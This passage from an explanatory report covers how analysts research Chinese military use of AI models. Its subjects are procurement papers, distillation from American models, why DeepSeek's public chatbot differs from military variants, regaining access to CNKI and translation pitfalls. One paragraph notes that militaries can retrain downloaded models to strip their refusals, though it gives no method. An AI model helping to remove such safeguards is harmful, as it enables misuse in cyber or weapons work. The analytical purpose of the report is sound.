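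Papers by Chinese military researchers also record the opinions of possible users, including their doubts. Cheung and Lau describe concerns about overly aggressive target selection, unstable response times and tests with very small samples. But military researchers aren't necessarily experts on DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau also report that authors at an artillery academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3. The two models are the same size, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base. Either the academy's authors misunderstood the models or the summary is inaccurate.

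Such papers can also reveal where training data came from, which is very hard to infer from outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including research shared by the Jamestown Foundation, and found many cases of distillation from American models, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. In one paper, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit said they had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run inside military networks. This is good evidence of distillation because the researchers are describing their own work, but it applies to small specialised systems and can't settle whether Moonshot or DeepSeek distilled their main models.

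### Why the civilian chatbot is a poor guide

Even when a tender names a model, testing the public version reveals little about the military system. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to work with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick. "DeepSeek-70B" probably refers to a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. It is about a tenth of R1's size and has a different base, so anyone testing DeepSeek's app would be studying a different model.

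The military can also train a downloaded model on its own documents, remove its refusals and connect it to sensors or other software. If DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, researchers can't infer from that how a modified copy on a cyber range would respond. Capability tests of the public weights are somewhat more useful, because they show what the military had to start with. But a system for guiding drones may fail because of poor radar data or a lost radio link, however good its language model is.

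### Getting hold of the documents

Researchers can lose access to Chinese documents without warning. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. Because of this and the material's sensitivity, the team doesn't cite individual documents and asks readers with questions to contact it. Readers therefore can't easily check a translation or see whether a quoted sentence had an important qualification next to it. Saving a copy of each tender on the first visit protects researchers against its removal.

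Several Chinese government websites, including the Central Party School's, have also recently become inaccessible from many foreign locations, according to *China's Reverse Firewall* (Li, 2026), a news analysis in a partisan American outlet. A site that won't load may be blocking foreign visitors or may just be broken, so researchers should try it from several countries and from inside China before drawing conclusions.

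The best-known restriction on academic sources began in April 2023 and has largely ended. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a portal estimated to hold more than 90% of the country's scholarly publications, cut off foreign access to dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and census data, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*. The suspension followed a cybersecurity review connected to new rules on sending data abroad, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*.

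Access to the suspended databases began returning in March 2024 and should be fully restored for the University of California, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources*. Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* also lists them as restored. Older articles that describe them as closed are therefore out of date, at least for these universities. Researchers elsewhere still need an institution that subscribes, and the authorities could order another suspension.

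During the suspension, some researchers used a virtual private network to appear to be in China, while others bought documents from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, buying from these sellers works only for people who can read Chinese and navigate Chinese websites.

### Who reads and translates them

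Machine translation lets researchers search thousands of documents, but technical Chinese still needs expert readers, and few people know the language, machine learning and military purchasing well. For example, *mubiao jiance* (目标检测) can mean finding a military target or, in ordinary computer vision, detecting any object in a picture. Translating it literally as "target detection" would make a routine image-processing project sound like part of a weapon. Probasco and colleagues warn that some requests they classed under space targeting may concern surveillance or object detection instead.

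Several institutions translate important Chinese texts into English. Stanford University's DigiChina project translated China's 2017 national AI plan, and the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute translated a Chinese military textbook on strategy. CSET translates technical standards and compiles collections of purchasing records, and the Jamestown Foundation follows Chinese military journals.

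Translation doesn't ensure that anyone pays attention. Meinhardt and colleagues note that some analysts had followed DeepSeek from early on and that AI scientists around the world knew some of its methods, yet its success still came as a surprise in the wider American debate. Many of these institutions work mainly for American policymakers, which affects the texts they choose. A reader who depends on them will find a good deal about submarines, satellites and chip exports, but probably much less about how Chinese hospitals or schools use the same models.
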